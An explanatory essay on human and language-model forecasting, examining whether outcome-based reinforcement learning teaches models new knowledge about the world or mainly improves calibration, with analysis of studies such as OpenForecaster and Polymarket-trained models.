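### Many ideas or one theory

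Tetlock studied what separates good forecasters from bad ones long before the tournament. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 political and economic experts over about two decades. He used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one large theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and expect them to conflict. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialities.

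A large theory of politics is a kind of causal model, so the people with the most definite causal models forecast worst. Similarly, Meese and Rogoff found that formulas from economic theory predicted exchange rates less accurately than a forecast of no change. Foxes also think about causes, but they use several partial explanations and check them against each other, and combining imperfect explanations cancels some of their errors. The finding about political forecasters therefore counts against confidence in a single causal account, especially a wrong one.

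Tetlock's study can't establish much more than that. He did not assign thinking styles at random, and foxes may differ from hedgehogs in other ways. Simple rules that extrapolated recent trends did at least as well as either group, so answering many of his questions probably didn't require causal knowledge. He also scored forecasts of events, not advice about policies. A hedgehog who understands one mechanism very well could have a poor forecasting record across world politics and still be the right person to ask about that mechanism.

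### Superforecasters on AI progress

Looking up comparison classes works best when the future resembles some part of the past. AI progress was a harder test, and most superforecasters were unfamiliar with the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

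When the institute compared forecasts with outcomes, it found the same pattern on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Knowledge of the field evidently helped, though the experts were also too cautious. All four questions depend on how fast AI improves, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. The two groups were also about equally accurate over all the questions that had been settled. Still, the result suggests that a forecaster with good habits can be badly wrong when she lacks a model of what drives change.

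### From people to language models

Some of this should carry over to language models. Like the volunteers, a model already knows a great deal before it is trained to forecast. Its forecasts are also noisy, since it can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of people's forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. A developer can similarly remove some of a model's noise, without further training, by averaging its forecasts over repeated runs.

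But the volunteers learned from advice in words, whereas forecasting training changes a model's parameters through rewards. The same advice probably appears many times in a language model's pretraining text, so repeating it in a prompt may not help. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies? (2024)* tried several strategies as prompts, and the plainest prompt scored best. That may have been luck, because the plain prompt produced low probabilities and most of the events didn't happen. The model's average probabilities for the events and for their opposites also added up to about 0.86 instead of 1, an inconsistency that few trained people would show.

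Good Judgment volunteers got much less feedback than the model Chandak and colleagues trained. The volunteers answered an average of 48 questions in the first year and 65 in the second, and questions stayed open for 102 days on average. Later in the tournament, people who had taken part in earlier years were not significantly more accurate than newcomers with the same training. So the experiments are good evidence about a short course of instruction, but poor evidence about learning from outcomes, because the volunteers saw very few. The model trained on roughly 52,000 questions and received its reward immediately. A learner with that many outcomes might pick up regularities that no person could find in 65.

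People also bring causal models to forecasting, learned by acting in the world as well as by reading about it. Training added no measurable information for volunteers who worked alone, but they may have had little left to learn from a 45-minute module. A language model with weaker causal knowledge would have more room to improve, but that doesn't show that rewarding its forecasts would supply the knowledge.

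Human forecasters and language models also have different incentives. In the last ten days before a question closed, the probabilities superforecasters gave to change fell too low on average. Satopää and colleagues suspect that they were trying to top the leaderboard, where rounding 5% down to almost zero usually helps. A model in training isn't competing for a rank, but its developers can choose a reward that penalises rare, confident errors more or less heavily. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Satopää and Tetlock, 2026) applies the BIN model to language models trained under five such rewards. It finds that models with similar overall scores had different mixtures of bias, information and noise.

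## How much outcome labels can teach a model

A single outcome carries very little information. A language model in forecasting training sees far more outcomes than any human forecaster, but a rough calculation shows that even together they carry little.

### Counting the bits

If a share *p* of yes-or-no questions resolve yes, the average outcome gives a forecaster who knows only the base rate

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

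bits of information. The maximum is one bit, when yes and no are equally likely. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would occur by some date. In a Metaculus tournament from early 2025, 18.8% of similar questions resolved yes, according to Mantic. If the training questions were alike in this respect, each outcome carried 0.70 bits and all 10,000 carried about 7,000. That is 870 bytes, the size of a 150-word paragraph in a text file.

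Mantic scored eight forecasts for each question. All eight rewards depend on the same outcome, so the extra forecasts add no information about the world. Going through the questions a second time adds none either.

For questions answered with a name, the estimate depends on how many names were plausible. Chandak and colleagues used about 52,000 such questions. If 32 names are equally likely for each question, learning the right one gives log₂ 32 = 5 bits, or 260,000 bits in total. But the model makes eight guesses per question and receives only a reward showing whether each guess was right, which provides at most one bit per guess. Eight different guesses yield 1.6 bits on average, since all of them are wrong three-quarters of the time, while eight identical guesses yield only 0.2 bits. One pass over the questions therefore provides between 10,000 and 81,000 bits.

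Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reaches a similar estimate from the way these algorithms work. Each update to the model is a direction multiplied by the advantage, which is how far the answer's score is above or below its group's average. The direction depends only on the model's own answer, so new information about the task can come only from the advantage. When answers are marked right or wrong, the advantage provides roughly one bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts in training, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits.

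| Training data | Number | Assumed bits each | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic's yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 0.70 | 7,000 |
| Names, with eight different guesses | 52,000 | 1.6 | 81,000 |
| Names, if the model saw them | 52,000 | 5 | 260,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts | 5.3 million | 1 | 5.3 million |
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 1 | 10 trillion |

The last row uses Thinking Machines' figure of about one bit per token and the low end of its "tens of trillions" of tokens. Its total is more than a billion times that of the first row. Most of those bits concern wording, and many are noise that no model could learn. But even if only one in 10,000 were about how events turn out, pretraining would provide a billion relevant bits.

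If rewards carry as little information as Thinking Machines estimated, a small number of parameters should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains a small set of added parameters. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion in the model. In supervised training on large datasets, small sets of added parameters could not store all the information.

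Yes-or-no forecasts have one advantage over hard maths problems. *bits per sample* points out that for most of training, an attempt in reinforcement learning carries far less information than a sample in supervised learning. A maths problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts gives about 0.01 bits per attempt, while the outcome of a forecasting question gives 0.7 bits however weak the model is.

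### What a few thousand bits can change

At one bit per token, a model could get 7,000 bits from about 5,000 words of text. That is too little to learn who governs each country or the history of every central bank. Any detailed knowledge a trained forecaster has must come from pretraining or from the documents in its prompt.

General rules, however, can be short. Whether aid cuts cause crises or crises cause aid cuts is one bit of information for a model that already represents both possibilities. A habit such as lowering every forecast of dramatic change by a third also takes only a few bits to specify, and it affects every later forecast. Mantic's training raised its model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, so the average surprise at an outcome fell from 0.61 to 0.54 bits. Over 100,000 new questions, that reduction would add up to about 7,000 bits, as much information as all the training outcomes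 contained.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used GRPO to train only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. This raised the model's average on six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model with 13 trained numbers scored 91%, compared with 83% when the same numbers were trained on worked solutions with supervised learning.

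The exact gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues took the untrained and fully trained scores from another paper, and they give two different starting scores for GSM8K, 76% and 88%. But 26 bytes seem too few to hold much mathematics. They suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also found that larger models needed smaller updates, which fits this explanation. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining may have included similar problems.

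The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a reason why so few bits have such large effects. The information in next-token training covers everything in a text, most of which is irrelevant to any given task. A reward concerns only success at the task, so nearly all of its information is relevant. This account is speculative, but it would explain why reinforcement learning can transform a model's performance in a few hundred steps but could not teach it a language from scratch. For forecasting, it suggests that rewards can greatly change how a model uses its knowledge of politics, as long as the model already has that knowledge.

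### Adding abilities or bringing them out

Researchers disagree about whether a model can gain a new ability by using its knowledge differently. Most of the evidence comes from maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a test called pass@*k*, in which a model gets *k* attempts at each problem and passes if any of them is right. If its chance of success per attempt is *p*, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The test measures reliability when *k* is 1, but when *k* is in the hundreds it comes closer to measuring whether the model can solve a problem at all.

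An invented example with two problems shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

| | Before training, 1 attempt | Before training, 256 attempts | After training, 1 attempt | After training, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 20% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 99% | 0.1% | 23% |
| Average | 11% | 99.7% | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. Given 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a maths test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Among 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the original model solved at least once, it had produced valid reasoning for 24. Yue and colleagues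 conclude that the trained model's abilities are "bounded by" those of the original. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, did extend what a model could solve.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same crossover at 64 attempts, but it tested only 30 problems, so the confirmation is weak. Nvidia researchers replied in 2025 with ProRL, arguing that longer training on more varied tasks does let models solve problems they couldn't solve before.

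Experiments with made-up tasks can give clearer evidence, because the researchers control what the model knows beforehand. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) invented an arithmetic with scrambled symbols and two kinds of problem, one easiest to solve by working forwards and the other by working backwards. They used worked solutions to teach copies of a small model one method or both, then rewarded correct answers on longer problems. The copies that knew only one method levelled off at about 60% or 50% accuracy, depending on the method. The copies that knew both at first chose between them at random, but reached at least 95% by learning which method suited which problem. No new method appeared in any of the runs.

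Training can also make a model reliable enough at each step to complete a chain of them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the whole chain 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises each step to 70%, the chain succeeds 17% of the time. They trained models only on single steps in invented algebraic systems and tested them on chains of two to five. Success on a chain correlated strongly with the product of the success rates on its steps. They call the result a new capability but grant that training may not have given the model any new knowledge. Yue and colleagues might describe the same result as better use of an existing capability, so part of the dispute is over terminology.

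Some evidence suggests that models also learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) rewarded models for solving two maths problems chained together, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model got 69% right, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a number puzzle built kinds of expression that did not appear in training.

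Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, depending on the model's state before training. If the model already produces full solutions sometimes, rewards make them frequent. If it has the component skills but rarely combines them, rewards may teach it to do so. If it lacks a component, it has to learn that component some other way. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) similarly finds that reinforcement learning builds complex skills only on top of sufficient basic ones. In Qu's experiments with three small models, even mastering every component could be insufficient, because a model that never happened on a complete solution got no reward and didn't improve.

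The standard pass@*k* test is uninformative for yes-or-no forecasts, because a model that answers yes on one attempt and no on the next always passes. But Qu's distinctions still apply fairly well. A pretrained model can estimate base rates, judge sources and reason about budgets and elections, though it doesn't always do so when it should. Outcome rewards could make it use these skills more consistently and combine them better. They can't give it an understanding of, say, a country's banking system if neither pretraining nor the prompt provided one.

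Combining skills is also harder to learn in forecasting than in maths, because a forecasting reward depends only on the final probability, whereas Wang and colleagues' models received a reward for each step. Lee and colleagues warn that the final probability can be a mere guess. If a guess from the base rate usually scores about as well as a chain of five judgements, training will do little to favour the chain.

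### When a good forecast loses

A correct forecast often scores worse than a wrong one, whereas a correct answer to a maths problem always earns the reward. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% gets a better Brier score than the correct forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The correct forecast does better only on average, with an expected score of 0.21 against 0.25 (lower is better).

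To detect an error of size δ in forecasts of events with a true chance *p*, so that the difference in Brier score is twice its standard error, takes about

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions. At *p* = 0.7, an error of 20 percentage points takes 84 questions and an error of 5 points takes about 1,300.

A general habit such as overconfidence affects every question, so 10,000 outcomes can correct it even when it is slight. A mistaken belief about Thai coalitions might affect only 20 of those questions, and by the same formula, 20 questions are enough to detect only errors of about 40 points or more. Outcome training should therefore correct general habits, which largely determine calibration, much sooner than specific beliefs. Some political knowledge is also general, such as how coalitions behave across many countries, but a network can pool the evidence for it only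 if it already treats those cases as alike.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, tested whether small models can learn despite this noise. The first experiment trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for coming close to the true answer. Another treated the answer as a probability, so that an answer of 70 became a label of 100 with a 70% chance and a label of 0 otherwise. The true answer still earned the highest reward on average. A third version rewarded only the correct format.

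With true answers as labels, the model got about 75% of the problems right. With random labels it got about 65% after 512 examples, and with format rewards alone about 67.5%. Levy concludes that the noise usually does active harm. That is doubtful, because the 2.5-point difference between random labels and format rewards is only one standard deviation of the random-label runs, and the figures for true answers and format rewards each come from a single run. The 10-point gap between true answers and random labels is much more convincing.

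Levy also trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on real questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. With real outcomes as labels, the models ended up answering 50% to every question. Always answering with the base rate would have scored better unless half of the questions resolved yes, and a base rate takes very few bits to learn. So the failure was probably due more to the training than to a lack of information in the outcomes. In a note dated October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which distorts forecasts of uncertain events, and says this weakens the outcome-based results. Mantic left out the division and improved a far larger model by training it on real outcomes.

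Levy had more success with prices as labels. A price of 30 cents on a prediction market implies a 30% chance, so it avoids most of the luck in a single outcome. It can also carry more information, up to 6.6 bits if every price from 1 to 99 cents is equally likely. Levy took the 512 busiest markets on Polymarket, gave the models short news summaries and rewarded them for matching the price. Levy scored the forecasts by cross-entropy, which is lower when they are closer to the market price.

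| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.66 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | not trained |

The three Qwen models finished at about the same level, allowing for noise, which Levy takes as a sign that the short summaries limited all of them. All three also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024, at matching market prices, but only the Qwen models had trained on that task. The measure heavily penalizes confident disagreement with the market, so a model could improve its score a lot by avoiding extreme answers. Some of the markets were also nearly settled by the time the models saw them. One question was whether a ceasefire would break by July 2025, but its summary dated from October. Anything the models learned about the events behind the prices came from the traders, much as a model learns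 from a stronger one in distillation.

### Richer labels

Developers can get more information from the same events by asking for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a model forecasts inflation as a bell curve with the wrong centre. Correcting the centre by asking whether inflation will exceed a threshold takes about 1.6 times as many questions as asking for the figure itself, even if the threshold is in the middle of the true range. It takes twice as many if the true figure exceeds the threshold one time in five, and seven to eight times as many if the threshold is two standard deviations from the middle, so yes-or-no questions about unlikely events waste the most information.

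Mantic's model predicts a full range of dates for when an event will happen, but Mantic calculates the reward from a single probability taken from that range. Scoring the prediction against the actual date, when there is one, would use more of what the model predicted. Mantic says it is already training models on multiple-choice questions and on numerical ones, such as questions about economic indicators.

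A different problem is that the reward doesn't show where a forecast went wrong, and linked questions could help with this. Suppose a model gives a low chance of a government crisis after a donor cuts aid, and the crisis happens. If it also had to forecast whether the budget would fall short and whether the army would go unpaid, the outcomes would show which step it misjudged. This is close to the subquestions that Lee and colleagues propose, and it would make forecasting more like Wang and colleagues' set-up, where each step gets its own reward. But linked outcomes can provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If unpaid armies nearly always lead to crises, learning that a crisis happened adds little to learning that the army went unpaid, and one unlucky event can throw off every forecast in the chain.

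By far the largest gain would come from training on the articles that report the outcomes. At one bit per token, a 1,000-token article carries about 1,000 bits (many of them about wording), compared with 0.7 for the yes-or-no answer that a question writer takes from it. Thinking Machines notes that its limit of one bit per attempt may apply only to current kinds of algorithm, and that methods which also train a model to predict what it observes could extract more. A developer would have to score the model's forecasts for a given week before training it on that week's news, because a model that has read the news can no longer forecast it. Such a model might well learn more about the world than one trained on rewards alone, but it would learn most of it by next-token prediction.

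## Whether training improves knowledge or only calibration

If outcomes contain enough information to correct a model's systematic errors but little about particular countries or companies, forecasting training should improve calibration most. It should improve discrimination mainly where those errors had reduced it. The main training runs can partly test this, although their headline result is usually a Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination.

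### A 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket

Turtel and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers. They trained it on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and in later runs added 100,000 software-generated questions. For each Polymarket question, they chose a random date while trading was open and put news headlines from before that date into the prompt. The reward was the Brier score. They tested the models on 1,265 later questions and compared the models' forecasts with those of OpenAI's o1 and with the market price at the same moment.

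The last column below subtracts ECE squared from each Brier score to estimate roughly what would remain if someone corrected each forecaster's confidence. The estimate is rough because the calibration part of a Brier score equals ECE squared only if all forecasts are off by the same amount, and is larger if the errors are uneven. ReMax is a method related to GRPO that compares each answer with a learned baseline. The ReMax row averages seven forecasts per question.

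| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | ECE squared | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.207 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.186 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 | 0.003 | 0.189 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.193 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 | 0.002 | 0.149 |

By this estimate, better calibration accounts for only 0.004 of ReMax's 0.025 gain. The true share could be higher, because the untrained model's errors were surely uneven. But for better calibration to explain the whole gain, the untrained model would have to be off by about 32 points on just over a quarter of its forecasts and perfectly calibrated on the rest. That seems unlikely, so training probably improved discrimination.

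The model may have improved by becoming less erratic, as with the human volunteers, without learning more about the world. If the untrained model's forecasts typically varied by 12 points from run to run, averaging seven of them would improve its score by about 0.012, half of what the training achieved. The table doesn't include a seven-run average for the untrained model, which would test this. Averaging can't explain all of the improvement, though, since the GRPO model did almost as well and Turtel and colleagues don't describe it as an ensemble.

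Another possibility is that the model learned how often different kinds of market resolve yes. Polymarket asks many questions of the same type, such as whether Donald Trump will say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. A model that learns that these questions rarely resolve yes will better separate the questions that resolve yes from those that resolve no across a mixed set, but its improvement will reflect knowledge of Polymarket more than knowledge of politics.

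The comparison with o1 depends more on calibration. Turtel and colleagues report that the ReMax ensemble was significantly more accurate than o1, meaning it had a better Brier score. Roughly two-fifths of its lead disappears in the last column, and more would disappear if o1's errors were uneven. The market's lead over the trained model comes almost entirely from better discrimination. Traders knew a good deal that the model did not, and training closed about 40% of the original gap.

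The choice of algorithm alone had a large effect on confidence. With the original form of GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced the share of forecasts outside the 10–90% range to 8%. Comparing only these two models would suggest that forecasting training mostly changes a model's confidence.

### What the trading profits show

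Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets using each model's forecasts. If the model's probability was above the market price, they bought one share that paid a dollar if the event happened. If the probability was below the price, they bet one share against the event. Each bet had a one-cent fee. Over the whole test set, the ReMax ensemble made $52 and o1 made $39.

A profit suggests that the model's forecasts contain information missing from the price. If the bets were independent, luck alone would typically move the total by about $14, so a $52 profit is hard to explain by chance. The $13 lead over o1 is much less convincing because it comes only from questions where the two models bet on opposite sides. If that happened on a quarter of the questions, luck would typically produce a difference of that size.

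However, a model can beat the market price without any knowledge of the individual events. If traders tend to overpay for exciting outcomes, a model that assigns low probabilities to all such outcomes will make money. A simple rule such as "always bet against events priced below 20 cents" would be a useful comparison.

*Future-as-Label* (2026), by Turtel and a partly different group, reported a larger gain. Training Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error. If the gap between confidence and frequency halved everywhere, the squared gap would fall by three-quarters, so better calibration could explain the whole 27% only if miscalibration had made up 36% of the original score. With a starting score of 0.25, that would mean typical calibration errors of 30 percentage points. Sarfati and colleagues found errors nearly that large in a general model, but on questions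 answered with a name. On yes-or-no questions, the 14-billion-parameter model started with errors of about 9 points. Discrimination therefore probably improved here too, but the changes in Brier score and calibration error can't establish it. Comparing AUROC before and after training would show whether it did, because correcting a model's confidence by a fixed rule that preserves the order of its forecasts leaves AUROC unchanged.

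### OpenForecaster and the right name

Questions answered with a name give better evidence, because a model that only adjusts its confidence still gives the same names. If it gets more names right, something other than calibration has improved. OpenForecaster, from Chandak and colleagues, is the most informative case because it answers such questions.

To create the training questions, Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write three questions about each of 248,000 articles from five outlets, with more than three-quarters of the articles coming from Forbes and the Hindustan Times. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected 60% of the 745,000 candidates, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the question, and then kept the best question per article. Chandak and colleagues then removed leaks and dropped questions that had numerical answers or concerned events before 2024, which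 left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the candidates. Training on 10,000 fully filtered questions produced a better forecaster than training on 30,000 filtered only for leaks.

For the final test, they used five other outlets, including Al Jazeera and Fox News, and events from May to August 2025. News reports sometimes appear long after the event, so an article from a month before the supposed date could already contain the answer. They therefore had a model with web search find the earliest date on which each outcome was known, discarded questions settled too early, and checked the rest by hand. This left 302 of 1,000 questions. They skipped this process for the training questions because of the cost, so some of those questions probably rewarded the model for finding an answer already in its prompt.

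Their version of the Brier score can be split up much like the ordinary one. Take all answers with the same stated confidence *q*, and let *o* be the share of them that are right. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one −*q*², so the group's average is 2*qo* − *q*², which equals *o*² − (*q* − *o*)². Averaging over all groups gives

$$\text{score} = a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(o) - \text{calibration error}$$

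where *a* is the overall share of right answers. The middle term measures how well the model separates its own right answers from its wrong ones.

After training on 20,000 questions of this kind, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 207 validation questions from The Guardian rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and its score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The rise in *a*² accounts for 0.013 of the 0.095 gain in score, or about a seventh. The rest came from better calibration and from confidence that better separated right answers from wrong ones. The accuracy gain amounts to about six questions, which could be chance.

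The final model, trained on the full set with news passages in the prompt, gained more. Averaging the results that Chandak and colleagues list by question type gives an accuracy of 36% before training and 43% after, or about 13 more right answers out of 207. This is better evidence that something besides calibration improved, though it may slightly overstate the gain because they used the same 207 questions to choose the reward and other settings.

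On the separate test set, OpenForecaster answered 33% of the questions correctly. It was more accurate than Qwen3-235B but somewhat less accurate than the other large models. Its Brier score was better than that of the much larger gpt-oss-120b. By the formula above, a model with fewer right answers but a better Brier score must be better calibrated or better at judging which of its answers are right. OpenForecaster's lead in Brier score over more accurate models therefore comes from its confidence estimates, although its gain over its own starting point does not.

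One example shows how much a model can raise its score just by becoming less confident. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The untrained model's answer was South Korea, with 85% confidence, which scored −0.72. Halfway through training, its answer was still South Korea, but with 60% confidence. By the end, its answer was China, with 30% confidence, which scored −0.09. The correct answer was India, so the 0.63 improvement came entirely from lower confidence in a wrong answer.

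### Three rewards and the answer "Unknown"

Chandak and colleagues trained the same model with three different rewards. When they rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose but the Brier score fell below zero, so the model would have scored better by always stating zero confidence. This is expected because the reward ignores stated confidence. When they rewarded only the Brier score, accuracy still rose, though by less. The sum of the two rewards worked best, giving higher accuracy than the Brier reward alone and about the same Brier score.

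The model trained on the Brier score alone answered "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of the questions, compared with 4% for the model trained on the sum. The second model's extra accuracy may therefore come from guessing on questions where the first answered "Unknown".

A well-calibrated guess that is right with probability *p* has an average Brier score of *p*². If a model starts guessing on another 36% of the questions and one guess in twelve is right, its accuracy rises by 3 points, but its Brier score rises by only 0.0025. This matches the reported pattern of higher accuracy at an equal Brier score.

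Such guesses require some knowledge, because the model must come up with a plausible name, but it had that knowledge before training and wasn't using it. To find out how much of the gain over the *untrained* model also comes from guessing instead of declining to answer, we would need to know how often the untrained model declined. Telling both models to always give a name would remove the problem.

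In another experiment, Chandak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate forecasts by the model Grok-3-Mini, and then trained it on outcomes. Accuracy rose and calibration became almost perfect, yet the Brier score was slightly worse. By the formula, this can happen only if the model got worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. That ability is separate from calibration, and a calibration curve doesn't measure it.

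### Where else the accuracy could have come from

After training on the same questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved the most. Its accuracy rose by 25 percentage points and passed that of Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. It kept improving as Chandak and colleagues added questions.

The comparison with Qwen3-8B suggests that Llama 3.1's gain is not strong evidence of new knowledge. Both models learned from the same outcomes, and Qwen3-8B gained about 6 points on the validation questions. The models differed mainly in what they could do beforehand. Qwen3's developers had already used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason at length, whereas Llama 3.1 had no such training and started from a poor score. Much of Llama 3.1's gain was probably in skills that Qwen3 already had, such as working through the passages in the prompt and ending with an answer in the required form. The reward included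 a penalty of 1 point for answers that the grading program could not read, so learning the format directly increased the reward.

Format is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-8B. If it had merely learned how to phrase an answer, or to guess more often, one would expect improvement on every subject. The gains were uneven:

| Subject | Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news | 20 | 21.7% | 33.3% |
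| Australian news | 15 | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| US news | 21 | 41.3% | 44.4% |
| Sport except football | 37 | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Football | 30 | 34.4% | 33.3% |

The numbers are small, and the improvement on world news comes from two or three questions. Still, the model got no better on 67 questions about sport, where the answers are also mostly names.

This pattern could arise because the model learned something about how politics works or because it picked up recent facts. Qwen3 often treats events of 2024 as if they were in the future. The training questions ran until April 2025, the month before the test period began. They covered the US election and the start of a new administration, and 45% of the answers were people's names. A model rewarded for naming the new office-holders in questions from February would have an advantage on questions from July. Such facts help with predicting politics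 for months or years, whereas last season's football results soon become less useful for predicting matches.

Chandak and colleagues give an example that fits either explanation. The model had to predict who would give Harvard one week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. The question's background mentioned that the secretary of state issues such orders. Before training, the model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the news passages reported that she had made a similar demand. After training, it identified that the question concerned the secretary of state and correctly answered Marco Rubio, with 70% confidence.

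The model had learned to read more carefully, but it also needed information about who was secretary of state. It wrote that Rubio had held the post in 2024, but he took office in January 2025. It may have retained some information about his nomination from pretraining, or learned to connect him with the post from rewards. Neither would be a model of how American government works, and the careful reading would be useful in any field.

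Rewards can teach such facts only slowly, since the model has to produce the right name before it gets any reward. But the model went through the training questions five times, making eight attempts at each question every time. Turtel and colleagues avoided such repetition because, in their experience, a model that sees the same questions again after the outcomes are known overfits severely and in effect "learns the future".

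Two other results are weak evidence against this explanation. Training in date order worked no better than training in random order, although recent facts should have helped most if they came last. The trained model also outperformed the original in every month from May to August, whereas an advantage from recent facts should shrink over time. But four months is a short time to detect such a decline, and only 47 of the test questions were settled in August.

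The remaining examples suggest that the model may have learned a simpler rule, which is to name the favourite. After training, it switched to three strong favourites: Tadej Pogačar as leader of the Tour de France, Andrew Cuomo as the Democratic nominee for mayor of New York, and Scottie Scheffler for the best round among three golfers. Pogačar was correct, but the other two replaced correct answers (Zohran Mamdani and Viktor Hovland). Naming the favourite is a good forecasting strategy, and a few bits are enough to convey it. A handful of chosen examples can't show that the model follows this rule in general, but comparing its answers with betting odds would test this.

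### From names to yes-or-no questions

A model that understands politics better should forecast better however the question is phrased. If it knows more about who is likely to become prime minister, it should also give better answers to "Will Svyrydenko become prime minister?"

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 questions answered with a name, on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, or on 10,000 of each. Training on name questions alone did not improve its forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on yes-or-no questions alone raised its score on name questions only slightly, from −0.009 to 0.004, while training on name questions raised it to 0.086 and training on the mixture raised it to 0.065.

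This is some of the strongest evidence against a general gain in knowledge, because both kinds of question are about the same world but require different skills. For a name question, the model has to think of candidates and then judge its own best guess, which is usually wrong. For a yes-or-no question, somebody else has chosen the event, and the model has to decide how likely it is. Training seems to have improved these two skills largely separately.

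However, the training questions also differed in subject. Those answered with names came from Forbes, whose readers care about different things than Metaculus readers do. A cleaner test would be to write both kinds of question about the same events and train on only one kind.

In their final recipe, Chandak and colleagues followed the 52,000 name questions with only 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, in separate batches, and found this essential for good results on that format. Their answers carry at most 2,000 bits in total, which is plenty for learning how to state the probability of a given event but very little for learning about the events themselves. This suggests that the added questions mainly improved calibration.

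With that addition, OpenForecaster did well on some outside benchmarks. On 86 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from FutureX, it was much more accurate than far larger models, though with so few questions each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. On 449 Metaculus questions, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was far behind gpt-oss-120b. It had a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b on questions answered with a name. Its rank among models therefore depends on the form of the question, which would be unexpected if rank mainly reflected knowledge of the world.

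### Better confidence on trivia and science

Forecasting training also improved the model's calibration on three tests that don't involve forecasting. SimpleQA has short factual questions that models often get wrong, GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The model answered them without news passages, and its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely than before training.

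Chandak and colleagues claim a gain in calibration on these three tests. They plot accuracy on general benchmarks separately and do not claim that it rose. The calibration gain is real transfer, because it appears in fields absent from the training questions, and people who credit pretraining would also predict it. Training on news events brought the model's confidence closer to its actual accuracy, which is as useful in chemistry as in politics.

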